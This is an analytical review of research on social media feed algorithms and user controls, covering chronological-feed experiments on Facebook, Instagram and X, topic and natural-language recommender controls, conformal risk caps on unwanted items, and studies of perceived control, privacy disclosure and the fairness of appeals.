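*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of the chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, conducted in cooperation with Meta. According to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023), about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users consented to take part between October and December 2020. The researchers moved a random sample of them to a chronological feed, while the control group kept the platforms' usual algorithms.

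People on the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active there. On Facebook they saw less content that was uncivil and more from moderate friends. But they also saw 15.2 percent more political content and 68.8 percent more content from untrustworthy sources. The probable reason is that Meta's algorithm pushed down unreliable sources as well as personalising the feed, and a strictly chronological feed cannot do that.

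After three months, the two groups showed no significant difference in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

The 68.8 percent increase in content from untrustworthy sources may overstate the usual effect of a chronological feed. Meta changed its news feed algorithm around the election, and from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021 users saw more news from trustworthy sources relative to untrustworthy ones. Much of the experiment fell in that period, so the control group probably saw less untrustworthy content than usual, which would make the chronological feed look worse by comparison. The increase also started from a small amount. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, a related study, found that average users saw relatively little content from such sources. In one of its experiments, cutting this content by about 70 percent had no measurable effect on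 attitudes, even among people who had seen a lot of it. An increase of similar size probably had little effect on most people's opinions either.

For a teenager who cannot stop scrolling, the fall in time spent is the more relevant result. However, it was measured in adults, and less time on one app may not mean less time on the phone. Meta argues that teenagers who face restrictions on one app "simply move to another". Meta has an interest in saying so, since it wants TikTok and YouTube to accept the same terms, but the argument is plausible.

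A chronological feed may also change how people feel while they read. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, studied 806 users of Twitter, now X, in February 2023. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets the platform's algorithm would have shown, and the team collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated both sets of tweets, mixed together in random order.

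Milli and colleagues reported differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings usually vary. On this scale, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a moderate one. Tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24). They also made readers feel worse about their opponents (by 0.17). These are immediate reactions to single tweets, so they do not contradict the absence of lasting changes on Facebook and Instagram.

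For each tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see others like it. Overall, they rated the algorithm's choices 0.06 standard deviations higher than the tweets they would see without it, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. Someone who switches the algorithm off therefore gets political posts they like better and, on average, other posts they like slightly less. The overall difference is so small that most people have little reason to look for the switch on grounds of satisfaction.

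Milli and colleagues then ranked the same tweets, about twenty per person, by what each participant had said they wanted. The resulting feed contained less anger and less partisan hostility than the algorithm's. Almost all the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The test was also limited to a pool of tweets, about half of which engagement ranking had chosen. Even so, it suggests that some of the harm comes from the choice of ranking signals, and that switching off ranking altogether is a rather crude remedy.

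### Switching on and switching off on X

The Facebook and Instagram experiment turned off the algorithm for people who were already used to it. If the algorithm had changed their opinions earlier, three months without it might not change them back. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) were able to study the effects of turning the algorithm on as well as off, because X let users choose between an algorithmic feed ("For you") and a chronological one ("Following").

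In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov, and 4,965 completed the study. At the start, 1,206 of them were using the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Among people who began on the chronological feed, comparing those who switched with those who stayed gives the effect of turning the algorithm on. The same comparison among people who began on the algorithmic feed gives the effect of turning it off.

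| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning the algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X no less than before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points (not significant) |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 points | +0.9 points (not significant) |
| Finds the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 point (not significant) |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points (not significant) |
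| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points (not significant) |

On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, turning the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Turning it off moved them 0.02 in the same direction, an effect indistinguishable from zero. The switch-off group was three times larger, so too few participants cannot explain the lack of a detectable effect. The published p-value implies a range of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 for switching off, and even the bottom of that range would reverse only a quarter of the shift caused by switching on. Neither change affected party identification or hostility between parties.

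The feed influenced people's views, and seven weeks without it did not reverse the influence. This matters for judging the safeguard, whichever way the views moved. A move towards conservative opinions is not a harm in itself, and some people would welcome it.

The most likely explanation is that the algorithm changed whom people follow. X's algorithm showed about 20 percent more conservative posts than the chronological feed, and 58 percent fewer posts from news organisations. People who switched to it began to follow conservative activists, and a chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows. Gauthier and colleagues checked what these people would have seen if they had returned to the chronological feed at the end of the study. Conservative accounts would have supplied 60 percent more of their posts than they did for people who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout.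 This figure comes from the minority of participants who installed a browser extension, so its exact size is uncertain.

Nobody in the experiment had the algorithm turned on and then off. The "on" results come from people who had earlier chosen the chronological feed, and the "off" results come from people who mostly had not, so the two groups may differ in how easily a feed persuades them. Gauthier and colleagues found the same asymmetry after adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but concede that they could not adjust for traits such as a desire for control. The change in follows still makes their account convincing, and that account offers a good explanation for why the Facebook and Instagram experiment found no change in attitudes.

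Someone who wants to escape an algorithm's influence therefore has to switch off the personalised feed and also go through the accounts they follow, removing the ones they found through recommendations. None of the available opt-outs removes those accounts automatically, but a platform could help by marking them.

### The option and the default

Most people leave the personalised feed on. In Gauthier and colleagues' sample, 76 percent were on X's default algorithmic feed before the experiment and 24 percent were using the chronological one. The 24 percent is probably high for an opt-out, since the study admitted only people who used X at least several times a month, and those on the chronological feed used it more often than the rest. They were also slightly older and more likely to have been to college (63 percent, compared with 56 percent of those on the algorithmic feed).

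Teenagers seem much less likely to use optional protections. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) examined internal documents from Meta and TikTok disclosed in American lawsuits. Screen-time tools, break reminders and parental controls often reached fewer than 2 percent of the minors on a platform. Before launching an optional break reminder, Meta correctly predicted that 99 percent of teenagers would not use it. A chronological feed might prove more popular than these tools, but their uptake is the closest evidence for what Instagram's new option will achieve among teenagers.

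A company that earns money from advertising has good reason to leave a chronological feed off by default, because such a feed substantially reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram. The documents show that TikTok's leadership initially required new screen-time tools to reduce usage by no more than 5 percent.

Of 1,000 teenagers on Instagram, 20 would use the chronological feed if 2 percent chose it, and 240 would if the share were the same as on X. If Instagram made that feed the default for everyone and half the teenagers switched back to recommendations, 500 would use it. At the 2 percent rate, having the option would account for 20 of those 500 users and the default for the other 480. The one-half figure is a guess, and Gauthier and colleagues cannot supply a better one because they paid participants to stay on their assigned feed.

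Randomised experiments on feeds mostly measure the effect of changing the default, because the researchers choose the feed. Guess and colleagues studied people whom the platform had moved to a different feed without their asking, so the results do not show how an opt-out affects the few who seek it out. Those few may have more self-control than other users, or they may equally be people who have noticed that they have a problem.

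The X experiment comes closer to separating the two. People in its first group had already chosen the chronological feed, and turning the algorithm on shifted their opinions by 0.12 standard deviations. Having the option therefore protected them from a shift of about that size. Averaged over all participants, three quarters of whom had not taken the option, the protection is about 0.03 standard deviations. Moving people from the default algorithmic feed to the chronological one did not change their opinions within seven weeks.

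These people already had established accounts, so the result may understate how much the default matters for political opinions. Someone who starts on a chronological feed chooses whom to follow before an algorithm has suggested anyone. If follows carry the algorithm's influence forward, the default should matter most on the first day, though this is an inference because Gauthier and colleagues did not study new accounts. Under the settlement, a thirteen-year-old opening an Instagram account will start with recommendations unless somebody changes the setting. Existing users of Facebook and Instagram spent less time there when the researchers moved them to a chronological feed, so the effect on time spent does not depend on starting early.

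The Dutch court ordered an option that is easy to reach and keeps the user's choice, which goes further than merely offering a non-profiled feed but stops short of making it the default. Fabbri ends by asking whether people will use it. The European Commission did not know either, and in August 2025 it invited bids for research that would include how often users switch to a non-profiled feed. Since January 2026, Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram have had a more accessible and durable switch than users in Belgium or Germany, under the same EU law and with the same feeds to choose from. If Meta published the share of users on the non-profiled feed in each country before and after the change, the difference would give a good estimate of how much placement and persistence increase use when the default stays the same.

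## Telling a recommender what you want in topics or words

Topic controls let someone who likes most of a personalised feed change some of the assumptions behind it instead of switching it off and losing what they like. Instagram's version, called Your Algorithm, began as a test on Reels in October 2025 and reached the main feed on 10 June 2026, so one set of choices now applies throughout the app. The man with the dieting clips could open it, find "weight loss" in a list of his supposed interests and remove it. This makes clear which subject he means, which pressing "Not interested" under a single clip does not.

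### Instagram's topic list

Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes a tool that opens with an AI-generated summary of the topics that influence what a person sees. Users can add topics, remove them, or type in what they want more or less of. Posts that Instagram recommends because of one of these interests carry a label such as "From Running", which users can tap to update their preferences.

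Recommenders have long represented posts as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that work like coordinates on a map, with similar posts close together. Nobody can tell from the numbers alone what interest they represent. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, explained in an essay reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* that language models can now describe a cluster of posts in words.

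In the same essay, Mosseri wrote that Instagram was still working on requests for particular people, moods and types of content. Users also could not ask for more posts from accounts they follow, as Bell (2026) noted in the headline of *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*. For that they need the separate "Following" view, which can show those accounts' posts newest first, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*. Later in June, Mosseri previewed quicker ways to open the tool, such as pulling down the home screen. Hutchinson (2026) objected in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* that the tests ignored some of users' biggest requests. The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026) names one of them, a chronological feed of the people they follow.

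Instagram's announcement gives no figures on how much a feed changes after an edit, and nobody outside Meta appears to have measured it. The announcement also doesn't cover whether a removed topic returns if the person keeps watching clips about it. Researchers could adapt the cloning method that Kaplan and colleagues used on TikTok to answer both questions for Instagram.

The audits that EU law requires may not fill this gap. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined how auditors from the accounting firm EY had checked Meta's recommender options under the Digital Services Act. In nearly identical reports for Facebook and Instagram, the auditors confirmed that users could easily find and change the options, but they overlooked how people experience the controls.

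Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* predicts that people "won't use it, of course," and suggests that Meta may be counting on this because automated recommendations drive its growth in engagement. The article has no usage data to support the prediction, but it fits the low uptake of the optional tools that Meta and TikTok have offered to minors.

### Requests in ordinary language

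Users cannot ask for, say, respectful posts by people who disagree with them by picking from a list of topics. In June 2026 Instagram was testing prompts in which users describe the content they want, according to the trade blog RouteNote. Carroll, Foote and colleagues had already worked out in *CTRL-Rec* (2025) how a large recommender could act on such requests.

CTRL-Rec has a language model judge a sample of items in advance, because judging every item against each request would take a billion queries per request on a platform with a billion videos. For a film recommender, one language model wrote requests of ten kinds, from one-off wishes to standing rules, and another scored how well randomly chosen films fitted them. The team then used 220,000 of these scores to train a model that predicts them with less computation. This model turns the request into one list of numbers and each film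 into another, then multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get the predicted fit. The system can prepare the films' lists beforehand, so a new request needs only one new list.

The predicted fit then joins the ranking score as one more weighted term:

*Score = usual score + w × fit with the request*

Suppose a dieting clip has a usual score of 0.9 and a woodworking clip 0.6. The man asks for fewer clips about food and weight, and the model puts their fit with his request at 0.1 and 0.8. If w is 0.2, the dieting clip still ranks first, by 0.92 to 0.76. If w is 1, the woodworking clip wins by 1.4 to 1.0. He typed the same words both times, so his control depends on who sets w. Carroll and colleagues expect platforms to do it, though they note that a platform could leave the choice to users. A platform that tunes w to maximise engagement may well keep it low. (In their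 own experiments, the researchers combined each film's two rankings instead of its raw scores, because that worked better.)

Predicting the fit takes little enough computation that the recommender can use it to help choose which items to consider. Most large systems pick a pool of candidates before ranking them, and reordering the pool achieves little if nearly everything in it is about dieting.

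Carroll and colleagues first tested the method on MovieLens, a public collection of about 32 million film ratings. They picked pairs of users at random and measured how close one person's top ten recommendations could come to the other's. Filters for genre and decade alone closed most of the gap between users with very different tastes. Adding CTRL-Rec cut the remaining distance by about 30 percent for similar pairs and by up to 45 percent for more distant ones. Ordinary users would probably do worse, because a language model wrote the requests with access to the target list, and only its best attempt counted.

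In the second test, 19 users of the film-rating site Letterboxd spent eight minutes with filters alone and eight minutes with filters plus written requests, with the order varied between people. On a seven-point scale, they rated the version with requests higher for control (5.4 against 4.4), satisfaction (5.7 against 4.9) and ease of expressing what they wanted (6.2 against 3.2). Films they had already seen made up 5 percent of its recommendations, compared with 15 percent for filters alone. They marked 16 percent of its films as interesting, compared with 14 percent for filters alone, but neither this difference nor the difference in reported effort was statistically significant.

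With nineteen people each trying both versions, the study could detect a three-point difference, but it could easily have missed a moderate fall in engagement, so it does not establish that written requests leave engagement unchanged. The participants could also see which version had the new feature, and people sometimes feel in control of a setting that does nothing, so the drop in already-seen films is better evidence than the ratings. The participants were film enthusiasts looking for something to watch in a half-hour session, whereas someone scrolling through short videos may never stop to write a request.

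### People who cannot say what they want

In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, Xie and Qi (2026) interviewed 12 daily users of Chinese recommendation apps. All of them found their feeds repetitive, and nine had wanted something different but couldn't say what. One said, "I can't search for a hobby I haven't heard of."

In a lab study, Xie and Qi gave 14 people a deliberately repetitive feed and a chat panel with the prompt "How can I help you?" Seven had not opened it after five minutes. Four of those seven later said they didn't know what to say, and three had not noticed the icon. For another 14 people, the software described the feed (about 75 percent food and fashion, for example) and offered options to click, such as less food or a surprise. This second group browsed 7.4 content categories on average, compared with 4.1 in the chat group, and its typical member typed nothing.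 The two groups felt about equally in control.

The wider browsing was partly due to the software, which mixed new material into the feed after each choice. Xie and Qi also work for Xiaohongshu, one of the apps their participants used. Half the chat group ignored an empty box even though the researchers had invited them to use the tools provided, so a control that waits for users to write may often go unused. Instagram's list avoids part of this problem, since it is easier to recognise an unwelcome topic than to name a missing one. But whoever writes the ready-made options influences what people think of asking for.

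### Political news and harm to others

When people can say what they want and get it, the effect on harm depends on what they ask for. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (a different team from the one that tested YouTube's buttons) tested this with political news in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026). They ran the experiment in late 2021 and first published it in 2024. They recruited American voters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online tasks. Of 850 people who completed a screening survey, 595 knew enough about politics to qualify, 146 took part, and 102 passed the attention checks. The researchers randomly split them into two groups of 51.

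The recommender chose from 35,000 articles on 11 topics, such as abortion and taxes. Each article had a political rating from −2 (extreme liberal) to +2 (extreme conservative). Participants first answered questions about their opinions and interests, and the system used their answers to make its initial ranking. They then read articles one at a time and voted them up or down until they had cast 30 votes, which took about an hour.

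One group could only vote, while the other also had two sliders for each topic, one for political stance and one for how much of the topic to show. The sliders displayed the system's current settings, so people could see what it had inferred about them. People would have to look for the sliders in an ordinary app, but here the software showed them after every five articles.

The team calculated three measures from the 200 articles that the system ranked highest for each person. Political stance was the average rating. Extremeness was the average distance from zero, so a feed split evenly between −2 and +2 has a neutral stance but the maximum extremeness of 2. Diversity ran from 0, when all the articles had the same rating, to 1, when the five ratings were equally common. As a fourth measure, the team compared the share of articles people liked in their first ten votes with the share in their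 last ten.

| Extremeness of the feed at the start | Change with sliders | Change with votes only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | +0.15 | −0.12 | +0.28 |
| Middle third | −0.43 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| Highest third | −0.40 | −0.01 | −0.39 |
| Everyone | −0.20 | −0.08 | −0.12 (not significant) |

(Some of the figures in the last two columns follow by subtraction from those the team published.)

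People whose feeds started out partisan used the sliders to moderate them, while those whose feeds started out mild made them somewhat more extreme. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues suggest that users were looking for a "sweet spot". The evidence for this is fairly thin, though it is the natural interpretation, since people generally move sliders on purpose. The researchers sorted people into thirds by how extreme their feeds were at the start, without asking how extreme they wanted them to be. Each third contained only about 17 people per group, and none of the differences remains statistically significant after the team's own correction for testing several measures. Taken alone, the rise in the lowest third could be chance. Extremeness scores also have a minimum and a maximum, so even aimless slider-moving would tend to raise the lowest scores and lower the highest.

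The feeds leaned liberal at the start. With sliders, the average stance moved 0.29 points towards the centre, while with votes alone it moved 0.10 points away, a significant difference. Diversity fell by almost the same amount in both groups (0.17 with sliders, 0.16 without). A feed can become both more moderate and less varied if centrist articles replace others. The sliders did not significantly increase the share of articles people liked overall, although they did increase it for people who started with a middling share.

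The slider group enjoyed the system less, perhaps because of the extra work, but felt better informed about how news recommenders work. The voting group believed it had seen a politically diverse selection, but this belief weakened sharply once the researchers showed them a chart of the articles they had received.

The dieting clips mainly harm the man who watches them, so letting him remove them reduces the harm. Someone who turns a slider towards the extreme has no complaint about the result, but if the articles make that person more hostile, the harm falls on people who never touched the slider. Ranking tweets by readers' stated preferences had the same weakness, since it left attacks on the other side about as common as before. The harm to others is only a possibility here, because Liu, Shivaram and colleagues measured feeds, not behaviour, and reading partisan news does not in itself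 hurt anyone. For content that does endanger other people, such as incitement to violence, the safeguard has to be something the user cannot adjust. A platform using CTRL-Rec could keep a fixed penalty in the ranking score for items likely to break its rules.

### A cap on unwanted items

Controls that people must operate themselves also protect only those who make the effort, and sometimes fail even them. About 8 percent of users of the Chinese video app Kuaishou who had rejected at least one video later saw a video they had rejected. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, which reports that figure, proposes capping the average share of items that viewers flag as unwanted, using a statistical technique called conformal risk control.

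The recommender scores every item and drops those below a cut-off. To choose the cut-off, the operator takes past data that it did not use to train the recommender, and works out what share of the recommended items people would have flagged at each possible setting. It then picks the most lenient cut-off for which

*n/(n + 1) × flagged share in the past data + 1/(n + 1) ≤ cap*

where n is the number of past recommendation lists. The second term is a safety margin, which allows for the possibility that the next person will flag everything.

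Suppose the cap is 5 percent and there are 99 past lists. If people flagged 5 percent of the items at a lenient cut-off, the formula gives 0.99 × 5 + 1 = 5.95 percent, which is too high. If a stricter cut-off lowers the flagged share to 4 percent, the formula gives 4.96 percent, just under the cap. With 9,999 lists, the flagged share could be much closer to the cap, and 4.99 percent would be low enough.

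The guarantee holds for any recommender, as long as new cases resemble the old ones. A sudden change in what people dislike would break it. The guarantee also requires that a stricter cut-off never raise the flagged share, and that at least one cut-off be strict enough to meet the cap.

Dropping items leaves gaps in the feed. The proposed solution is to fill them with videos the person has already seen and not flagged, assuming they won't flag them the second time either. In tests on 5,657 Kuaishou users, this failed when the system could reuse any unflagged video, because people had skipped some videos at first and flagged them later. The system met its targets when it reused only videos the person had spent some time watching, but the feed became more repetitive and the system predicted people's interests less well.

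The cap applies to the average, so a 5 percent cap allows half the users to get 1 percent and the other half 9 percent. At some settings in the tests, people who seldom flagged anything got a larger reduction than people who flagged often. The paper suggests calibrating a separate cut-off for each user with enough data.

People who never press a button still benefit from the flags of those who do, which is fairer than asking everyone to manage their own feed. But the cap covers only what people flag. A video that viewers hate but skip without flagging does not count towards it, and neither does an extreme article that its reader enjoys. An operator could meet the cap by moving the button to a deeper menu, because fewer people would then flag anything.

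## Experiments on whether control and appeals change outcomes or only perceptions

People's sense of control is a poor guide to the outcomes they get. In Xie and Qi's lab study, one group browsed far more widely than the other, yet both felt about equally in control. Researchers often evaluate controls and appeals by asking how satisfied people are or how fair a process seems. These ratings can rise while the errors, disclosures or refusals that harm people stay the same.

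### Adjusting a forecast

Statistical models usually forecast better than people do, but people tend to abandon a model once they have seen it make mistakes. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) tested whether a little control would change that. Participants estimated real high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test from nine facts about each student. The researchers told them that a model built on the same facts was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and paid larger bonuses for more accurate forecasts.

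Before making 20 forecasts, participants chose between the model and their own judgment. The researchers randomly varied how much those who chose the model could change its forecasts.

| Permitted changes to the model's forecasts | Chose the model, first study | Chose the model, second study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 | 73% | – |
| Up to 10 percentiles each | 76% | 71% |
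| Up to 5 percentiles each | – | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles each | – | 68% |

The first study had 288 participants and the second had 816. One group in the first study saw the model's forecasts and could use them however they liked. In both studies, people who could change the model's forecasts made smaller errors and earned more than people who could not, because more of them chose to use the model. People who had to either accept the model's forecasts unchanged or rely on their own often chose their own, which were less accurate.

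A third study, with 818 people, measured how adjusting the model's forecasts affected accuracy. In the first round, everyone had to use the model. People who could not change its forecasts made the smallest errors, and people who could change them freely did significantly worse. Those who could adjust by up to 10 percentiles fell in between, and their errors were not significantly different from those of people who could make no changes. In the second round, participants chose their own method. The average error was 17.9 percentiles for limited adjustment, 18.2 for the model alone, 20.3 for free adjustment and 24.5 for unaided judgment. These figures partly reflect who chose which method. But the researchers had randomly varied which kind of adjustment people were offered, and those offered limited adjustment made smaller errors overall.

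Control therefore improved accuracy in this experiment because participants could reject the model, which predicted better than they did. The woman who was denied a housing benefit cannot reject the agency's software, and she may have information about her income that it lacks. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that large adjustments may help when a person has information the model lacks, which is the situation appeals are meant for.

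Participants were also satisfied with surprisingly little control. Almost as many people chose the model when they could change its results by up to 2 percentiles as when they could change them by up to 10, although even perfect 2-percentile changes would only have cut its average error from 17.5 to 15.5. In the third study, people with a limit were as satisfied as people without one. An organisation could therefore win acceptance for an algorithm while giving up almost no control over it. This is good if the algorithm is accurate, but if it is biased, more people will rely on biased results.

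### Settings that do nothing

*The illusion of control* (2018), by Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues, reported that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had a control setting, whether or not the setting worked. In the online experiment, a "popularity" slider either filtered a Twitter feed or shuffled it at random. When the feed didn't match people's expectations, they often blamed themselves. People who think they misused a broken control have no reason to complain to the platform, so the fault is less likely to be discovered.

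Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, found a much smaller effect. The team included several of the original researchers. They had 762 American adults browse tweets on topics of their choice for 60 seconds, with one of five arrangements:

- tweets in order of time, with no control
- tweets in random order, with no control
- a slider that selected tweets by their number of likes
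- an identical-looking slider that showed a random seventh of the feed at each position
- a button that only swapped the first two threads

In 2018, the sham slider raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a seven-point scale. In the new experiment, the largest gap between any two groups was about 0.13 points, between the working slider and the random feed with no control. Only about 30 percent of people with a slider used it, which lowers the average effect. Even if those people accounted for the entire gap, the effect would be about 0.4 points per person, less than half the 2018 effect.

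Among people who used the sham slider, the estimated chance of a high score for feeling in control rose from 8 to 12 percent, and satisfaction probably rose slightly too. People who left the slider alone were no more satisfied, and the swap button had little effect. Hsu and colleagues think that people saw an improvement in the feed because they expected the slider to improve it. Further tests with 123 people browsing their own Twitter feeds also found little difference in average satisfaction.

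The 2018 interface may have inflated the original result. It showed only ten posts at a time, so even the sham slider was useful because moving it brought up new ones. Participants in the new experiment could get more posts just by scrolling. Hsu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it is convincing. Both sliders also responded at once, whereas YouTube users may have to guess for days at the effects of clicking "Not interested".

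Other evidence also suggests that choices with no effect on the outcome give people a false sense of control less often than psychologists once thought. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. Choosing between equivalent options, such as lottery tickets with the same odds, rarely made people feel more likely to win.

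People may prefer controls that affect them less than the alternatives. In an experiment on TikTok's feed, Monge Roffarello and De Luca (*Am I in Control?*, 2026) replaced autoplay with videos that people had to start themselves. This significantly increased participants' sense of agency and reduced the distortion in their sense of time. Participants preferred a feed divided into pages, although its measured effects were weaker.

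### Control over personal data

A control can work as intended and still leave people more exposed. Drivers who wear seat belts tend to drive more recklessly, which cancels part of the protection and puts pedestrians at greater risk. Economists call this the Peltzman effect. In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2013) looked for a similar effect in privacy.

Researchers asked 132 university students 40 questions for profiles on a campus networking site that was supposedly about to launch. Students could skip any question. The researchers told one group that the site would publish every profile, and the other that it would publish a random half. Random selection halved the risk of exposure but also reduced the students' control over whether their answers became public.

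Students who thought their answers were certain to be published answered 80.8 percent of the intrusive questions, compared with 61.5 percent in the lottery group. Had the site gone live, it would have published all of the first group's answers but only half of the lottery group's, or about 31 percent of the intrusive questions, so the first group, which had more control, would have exposed more than two and a half times as much.

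A second experiment, with 200 students, also varied the audience. When publication depended on a lottery, students answered far fewer intrusive questions if both teaching staff and other students could see the profiles than if only students could. When publication was certain, adding the staff made much less difference. Brandimarte and colleagues infer that control over releasing information distracts people from what others may do with it afterwards. In a third experiment, they gave people more control instead of less, and again found that feeling in control made people more willing to disclose sensitive information.

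The students actually disclosed their answers, which is better evidence than a rating of how safe they felt. But the site was a pretext, so nobody measured any harm from the disclosures. The lottery also added uncertainty while it reduced control, so students may have held back because they couldn't tell what would happen. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) gives some support to that reading. Its online field experiment found that uncertainty about risk explains why people who say they care about privacy readily disclose personal information. The experiment addressed a related puzzle but did not test control. The third experiment on control should be less open to this objection, since it increased control.

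The same risk may apply to recommenders that invite people to describe what they want. A user who asks for fewer clips about weight loss may get a better feed, but he also tells the company what is bothering him.

### Appeals and human involvement

In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) report a large online experiment on automated decisions against users' social media content. They compared several forms of appeal with no appeal, and asked people how fair, accountable and trustworthy the decisions seemed and how much control they felt. None of the appeal designs improved these ratings, although appeals might be expected to improve at least how people feel about a decision.

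Participants' written appeals suggest a reason. They disputed the decision itself and objected to the purpose of moderating content, to automation, and to the system's inconsistency. Reviewing a single post doesn't address those wider complaints. The ratings also don't measure how often appeals get posts restored. Measuring that would require records from real platforms.

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, got a different result with loans. Each of 267 participants read about Kim, a fictional applicant whom a bank had refused. The descriptions varied in whether the bank explained the refusal, whether a person oversaw the software, whether Kim could contest the result, and whether the loan was for a home or a holiday. Kim either had no appeal, could object and send new information to the original decision-maker, or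 could ask a different person to make a new decision based on the same information.

Participants thought the procedure was fairer when Kim could appeal. The right to contest had a large effect, accounting for about 14 percent of the variation in procedural fairness ratings that the other factors left unexplained. Explanations made the information Kim received seem fairer, but did not significantly change the overall rating of the procedure. The type of loan made no significant difference to either rating, and the two types of appeal had about the same effect.

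The procedural fairness score averaged the answers to seven questions. The right to contest had its strongest effect on the question about whether decisions could be corrected, but Yurrita and colleagues acknowledge that this result is nearly true by definition. Answers to two other questions, about whether Kim could express a view during the process and influence the result, stayed negative on a scale from −3 to 3 even with an appeal.

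| Kim's options | Could express a view | Could influence the result |
|---|---|---|
| No appeal | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Objection with new information | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| Fresh decision by another person | −0.65 | −1.30 |

The 2020 and 2023 results may differ because the researchers asked about different things. Yurrita and colleagues asked whether a procedure was fair, and an appeal obviously improves a procedure. Vaccaro and colleagues asked about automated decisions, which stay the same until somebody reverses them on appeal. The settings also differed, and people may expect more from a bank's appeal process than from Facebook's. Neither experiment can separate these explanations.

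Human oversight did not improve perceived fairness in the loan study. A bank employee checked only the cases in which the software had low confidence, and participants may still have thought the software was making the decisions. Further analysis suggested that oversight made the process seem slightly less consistent and more biased. Yet 75 of the 267 participants, across the conditions with and without oversight, asked for more human involvement. Some wanted the applicant to be able to discuss the application with an employee, which is not possible when the employee only checks uncertain cases behind the scenes.

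Two years later, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, did find that adding a person improved perceptions of the decision-maker. They asked 223 people about a city that was trying to detect illegal holiday rentals, using either software alone or software and a person. Participants rated the combination as more able and more benevolent, and in a further analysis as having more integrity. Those who rated the decision-maker's ability and integrity highly also thought the process was fairer. Whether the software used fixed rules or probabilities, and whether its data were public, had no clear effect of its own.

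One study asked about the fairness of a procedure, and the other asked mainly about the qualities of a decision-maker. Opinion surveys cannot show whether a person corrects more mistakes than a program, even if people readily imagine the person as kinder. Answering that question requires measuring reviewers' accuracy.

### Why perceived fairness is a poor measure of harm

The bank refused Kim in every version of the loan study, and nobody reconsidered the application. Participants' ratings changed because the description of the process changed. The study also could not have counted errors, because there was no correct answer about whether Kim deserved the loan. Suppose the hypothetical agency that wrongly refuses 1,000 people opens an appeals office that rejects every appeal. People who hear only that the office exists may well think the agency is fairer, even though all 1,000 refusals stand.

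Ratings can also fail to reflect real improvements. If the agency repairs a faulty income rule and prevents 500 wrong refusals a year, the people it spares will not know they were at risk, so they have no reason to rate the procedure higher.

People can't easily judge a system's accuracy or bias from their own case, and they tend to think a process fairer when it favours them. A system that wrongly approves many applicants could therefore receive high fairness ratings. Some participants in the loan study thought that software would remove human prejudice, and at least one thought an algorithm couldn't be biased. Yurrita and colleagues argue that designers should aim for "appropriate" perceptions, meaning that people rate a system as fair when it is fair. Testing for this would require comparing people's ratings with an independent measure of the system's fairness.

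### Why it matters anyway

Psychologists have good reasons to study perceived fairness for its own sake. Procedural justice theory holds that people care about how an authority reaches a decision as well as what they get. Building on work by John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Gerald Leventhal, researchers measure perceived fairness by asking people whether they could express their views, influence the result and have mistakes corrected, and whether the process was consistent, unbiased, ethical and based on accurate information. Unlike the dignitarian view of hearings, the theory makes testable predictions, such as that people with more influence over a process will more readily accept an unfavourable result as fair.

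The theory also predicts how people will behave afterwards. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) draws on the psychologist Tom Tyler's version, in which people who think a procedure is fair are more likely to see the authority as legitimate, and so to comply and cooperate with it. Greater compliance and cooperation would be a substantial practical gain for a tax office or a benefits agency.

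Decision subjects can also benefit, even when an appeal could not help them financially. A count of corrected errors does not measure how the hypothetical agency treated the 4,000 people it correctly refused, though a respectful hearing may be the only thing it can properly offer them.

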